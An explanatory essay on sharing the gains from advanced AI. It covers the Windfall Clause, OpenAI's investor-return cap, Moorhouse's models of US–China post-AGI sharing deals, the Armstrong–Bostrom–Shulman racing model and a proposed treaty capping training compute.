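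Bostrom thought early collaboration would be easier to agree on because the parties would have less to dispute while nobody knew who would benefit more from it. But he thought it would be harder to start, because few people at that stage would think superintelligence matters, so governments and companies would have little reason to hold talks. Governments' lack of interest in binding AI rules before 2022 supports this concern.

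Bostrom suggested that developers adopt a "common good principle" in the meantime, under which they would build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. Like the Outer Space Treaty's promise to benefit all countries, such a principle is easy to endorse as long as it requires nothing specific.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, compared sharing the gains from AI to insurance. Nobody knows who will build advanced AI, and an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, so most people would benefit from a scheme that redistributed some of the gains. They thought the same was true of power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

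Sharing might also cost the winner very little. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. Whether the winner shared anything at all would then matter more than the exact percentage. However, extra wealth may matter more in future than it does now, a point the reading guide takes from Bostrom's book. Billionaires today have too little time to enjoy much more money, but that would change if money could buy a much longer life.

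### The Windfall Clause

Companies could make a promise of this kind without waiting for governments. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Windfall clause* credits Bostrom with the idea, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. It would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of any above 10 per cent.

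Hardly any company would owe anything today. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco exceeded the lowest threshold. But a company that made a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when forecasters expect world output to be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, or nearly 10 per cent of it.

The promise costs little as long as such profits are unlikely. An earlier paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), estimated that signing would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present money for a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. That was roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 had given in cash. (Discounting at the 10 per cent a year they mention gives nearer $1 billion, which does not change the argument.) By the same method, a company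 with an even chance of such profits in five years would face an expected cost of about $1.5 trillion.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warned that "the clock is ticking". American law is another reason to sign early, since directors must act in their company's interest and courts judge a promise by what it was likely to cost when the company made it. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had recently valued at $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion. The options were reasonable at the time because that outcome was so unlikely. By the same logic, directors who expected huge profits soon would find it hard to justify signing the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company's willingness to sign should indicate that it does not expect to win soon.

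They also wanted companies to pay small sums well before they earned a windfall. The organisations distributing the money could then settle their procedures while little was at stake, and people would be more likely to argue about the merits than about their own shares. Young expected much the same of governments that negotiate early.

The clause has weaknesses that its designers recognised. Investors might prefer competitors that had not signed, although paying the public in shares instead of cash could reduce this problem. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might find loopholes or put pressure on judges and lawmakers. The essay *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that English law lacks a satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the contract.

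### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company was OpenAI's cap on investor returns. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that outsiders could invest in. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

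OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it completed a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept control and received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $1 billion under the 100-fold cap and had first claim on the company's value, up to $100 billion. If the company were worth $100 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $26 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4.9 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from its stake. The change therefore gave the nonprofit more if OpenAI was only moderately successful, and less in the extreme outcome that the cap was meant for.

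The cap ended before the situation it was designed for arose. It had become a problem because OpenAI needed more capital and investors had made part of their funding conditional on the restructuring. This is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues feared about competitors that had not signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason in May 2025. He said the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong ones.

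OpenAI's experience is only a small test of whether such promises last. The public was supposed to benefit but had no direct say, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object and obtained some concessions. A rival government would have more ways than the public did to make a state keep its promise, but no attorney general could take that state to court.

### A sure half or a chance of everything

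The same idea could apply to countries. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the United States and China could promise that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. An intelligence explosion is a period in which progress becomes very fast because AI does much of the work of improving AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources after the explosion to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, but a state that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

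They make a similar point about power within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that stop a small group from using AI to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could be in that group, those people will have more reason to block the rules.

A year later, Moorhouse developed the argument as it applies to states in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In the main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, and will end up with 10,000 units while the other is left with 1. If they agree in advance to share equally, each will get 5,000.

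Moorhouse assumes that governments value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, 1 unit has a value of 0 and 10,000 units have a value of 4. An even gamble between the two has an average value of 2, the same as a sure 100 units. The deal offers each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

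More generally, a state with a chance *p* of winning will give up the gamble for anything above 10^(4*p*) units. Whatever remains after each state receives its minimum is the surplus from the deal, which they can divide as they like.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
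| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

An even split suits both states only while the least the leader will accept is below 5,000, which is the case when each state's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but the follower has to accept less than half.

The surplus also tends to shrink while they wait. If the odds are even today and next year's news will make one side a 90 per cent favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side that is. Waiting reduces the surplus on average even if one side is already ahead. If the leader's chance is 80 per cent and could move to either 70 or 90, the surplus will fall from 8,409 to an average of about 7,700. A leader might still hold out in the hope of better terms, but Moorhouse argues that the follower could offer it a larger share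 to sign at once.

This shows that a deal that benefits both states exists, but not that they would find it. At even odds, both prefer any split between 1 and 99 per cent to the gamble, so they have a very wide range to bargain over. Fearon's worry about states holding out for lasting gains fully applies. An equal split is an obvious choice when the odds are even, but much less obvious when one side is an 80 per cent favourite.

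### How much depends on disliking risk

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how governments value resources. The next table repeats the calculation for governments that dislike risk less.

| How each government values resources | Sure amount as good as an even gamble | Surplus at even odds | Chances of winning at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their logarithm | 100 | 9,800 | 8% to 92% |
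| By their square root | 2,550 | about 4,900 | 30% to 70% |
| In proportion to the amount | 5,000.5 | none | none |

When value is proportional to the amount, each government expects 5,000.5 units from an even gamble, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get by sharing. The governments would then agree to share only if doing so also spared them something else, such as the contest in the first section's island example.

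The result also depends on what the loser ends up with. In Moorhouse's example, the loser has a tenth of what it has today, which may be too pessimistic for a country with nuclear weapons. If the loser ended up with 1,000 units, a 50 per cent chance of winning would be worth as much as a guaranteed 3,162 units, even with logarithmic values. An even split would then suit both sides only if each had between about a 30 and 70 per cent chance of winning.

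A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich probably values resources roughly logarithmically, since half of a vast economy would meet most of its needs, but one that wants to be stronger than its rival may not, because an equal split would leave it no stronger than that rival. The argument is therefore more convincing for wealth than for military power, where a decisive strategic advantage matters most.

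Moorhouse also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, they would together demand about 12,600 units when only 10,000 are available. A deal is still possible if both are somewhat overconfident, as long as neither puts its own chance above 92 per cent. But many American officials were at least that confident of their atomic lead in 1946, and people who judge the AI race by computing power may be that confident now.

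Uncertainty about the total can also help if the parties differ in how much they dislike risk. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will either both receive 100 units or both receive 10, with even odds. Annie cares only about the average, while Bob wants to avoid ending up with little. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. To Bob, the original gamble was worth as much as a certain 31.6 units, and the agreement raises that to 35.5. The payments depend on the outcome, as in the seabed talks.

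### Whether the winner would keep its word

A deal to share has little value if the winner can ignore it. A reader raised this objection to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of Moorhouse's paper, writing that history is full of powerful parties that broke earlier deals. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised a related concern, that existing agreements might weaken during very rapid change.

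In the main example, a winner that broke its promise would keep 10,000 units instead of 5,000. With logarithmic values, this raises the value of its position only from 3.7 to 4. The winner would do better to keep its word if breaking the deal carried more than about an 8 per cent risk of retaliation that left it with 1 unit. A government that wants the deal because it dislikes risk would be wary of breaking the deal for the same reason. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear retaliation.

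Most replies to the objection therefore try to prevent either side from gaining that much power. Moorhouse suggests that the two states could grow in proportion to each other, with each watching the other and retaliating against small breaches. This works only if both can observe the other's strength, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The American–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences was based on similar reasoning, since it kept both countries too vulnerable to attack without fear of retaliation. But Moorhouse concedes that a state might be able to build the decisive technology in secret.

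Better verification would help with secrecy. American and Soviet negotiators relied on satellites and inspectors. AI systems might be able to check a rival's compliance without revealing anything else they saw. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that exchange secrets during negotiations, report only the final agreement and forget the rest. Each government would still have to trust the AI system, and checking that a rival has not tampered with it may be as hard as checking the rival's weapons.

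In one of the stranger proposals, a state would put AI in charge of systems that would punish it for breaking the agreement. In another, the two countries would build a joint military force, run by AI, to enforce the agreement against both. Moorhouse is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods could work, but doubts that officials would trust such untested methods. A state that handed control of force to an AI system would also be taking the kind of risk that makes people worry about AI.

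An expiry date makes a deal less demanding. The two states could divide only the resources they expect to be useful within 20 years, and agree to negotiate again near the end. Moorhouse notes that the side that is stronger by then will demand better terms, and that both may race to be the stronger one. As a precedent, Moorhouse cites the Antarctic Treaty's provision for a review after 30 years, which arguably made the treaty possible because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. The treaty's history suggests that fear of conflict was a more important reason for the agreement.

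A narrower deal looks more promising on Moorhouse's own numbers. If the winner promises the loser only 5 per cent of its 10,000 units, then at even odds each side would value its prospects as highly as a guaranteed 2,200 units, compared with 100 without a deal. That is nearly four-fifths of the gain in expected utility that an equal split would bring. Even a state with a 99 per cent chance of winning does slightly better by signing. Breaking the deal gains the winner very little, so a less than 1 per cent risk of retaliation would be enough to deter it.

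These figures depend on logarithmic values and on the loser otherwise being left with almost nothing. They still give governments a reason to start by guaranteeing the loser a minimum, such as its territory and a modest share of the wealth, and to leave an equal division of power for later.

### Agreeing before anyone understands the terms

Another drawback of early deals is that people may sign away things whose value they do not understand. Moorhouse distinguishes this from ordinary bad luck, such as insuring a house that never burns down, which loses money but is not a mistake. Someone who signs away a share of future resources without imagining their possible uses may later see that the decision was poor even given what people knew at the time.

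During Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A few insiders became extremely rich. Governments that understand AI poorly could make a similar mistake in a deal with the United States or China, especially if they needed chips or money quickly.

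Moorhouse proposes several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. The law could limit how much anyone may stake, for example to 10 per cent of their claim on future resources. It could require people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or let a court or a trusted future AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start.

A treaty that limits the share each state commits is easier to defend than one that lets states cancel. A winner that wanted to keep everything could say that it had misjudged the terms, and it would have the best lawyers and the best AI to argue its case. Allowing states to cancel over honest mistakes therefore weakens the promise just when the loser needs it. A state that commits only a small share doesn't need that option as much, because it would lose less from a mistake.

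### When knowing your rival makes a race more dangerous

An AI race might be less dangerous if nobody knows who is ahead, even without an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and some upper limit, and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

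The teams also have different goals. The model's measure of this, enmity, is 1 if a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster and 0 if the team does not mind who wins. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for a few simple cases.

| Race | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill up to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
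| Two teams, enmity 1, skill up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, skill up to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, skill up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and skill levels of up to 2. If neither knows its own skill or its rival's, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting care by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But it would also raise the risk of disaster by one point in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams remain fully careful.

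If both teams know that one leads by 0.3, the leader can keep a care level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Its rival has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and would take enough of them to win if the leader were any more careful. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

In the model, the danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill, as in the table's last row, where the teams are less hostile. The danger always falls when teams are less hostile or skill matters more, and it usually rises when there are more teams.

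These results depend on strong assumptions: the first AI is decisive, every precaution slows its developer down, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and the teams choose their levels of care once, with no chance to bargain. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability conflict this neatly in practice. Customers may prefer safe products, and some research makes AI both safer and more useful. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for questioning assumptions.

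The case of complete ignorance has also become less realistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, because researchers did not know how hard AI would be to build or which methods would lead to it. Developers in 2026 can compare their models with their rivals' on public tests, though they know less about the models their rivals keep private.

Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and therefore to reach an agreement if one is needed. But the information needed to monitor a treaty could also show how close a rival is.

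A sharing deal would also do the most good in close races. The surplus from Moorhouse's deal is largest when the odds are even, and an informed leader has the least room for safety when its lead is narrow. A promise to share should also reduce enmity, since a team that will receive part of a rival's gains has less to fear from losing. The two arguments therefore support each other, as long as the teams believe the promise.

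### The gap between first and second

States could also limit AI development itself before they know who will lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and NATO members that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The paper is mainly about when states should loosen the cap, which earlier proposals had largely neglected.

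Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and writes that the states' incentives when they sign may "depend sensitively" on this gap. A larger gap would let the states choose conditions for loosening the cap that track the real danger more closely, even if those conditions were harder to verify and had no precedent. Finke does not model this effect, which holds only if the leading state mainly wants to reduce the risk from AI. A leader that cared more about staying ahead might use hard-to-verify conditions to keep the cap for as long as it suited them.

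Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out what developers must achieve before they can safely continue, for example in preventing misuse or keeping control of AI systems. If the parties could not agree on these conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it lapse. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, specifies a goal that would end the whole treaty once it was met.

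A seven-month lead is short compared with a five-year cap, and better methods can improve models without more computing power, so neither country could be certain of being ahead when the cap ended. This would restore some of the uncertainty that could help the two countries agree to a treaty. The United States would still expect an advantage, since its larger stock of chips would let it expand training faster after the cap.

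Any party could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He included the exit mainly in case a country outside the treaty began to catch up. The notice period is shorter than the present gap between the United States and China, so if the United States withdrew, China would not have enough time to close the gap. A Chinese withdrawal would threaten the United States less, so the clause would give the leader more bargaining power than the follower.

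Finke expects states to comply mainly for the sake of their reputations, but that gives a state little reason to comply if it thinks it is about to win. A fixed end date is another weakness. If companies were confident that governments would not renew the cap, they could spend its last years preparing to expand as soon as it ended.
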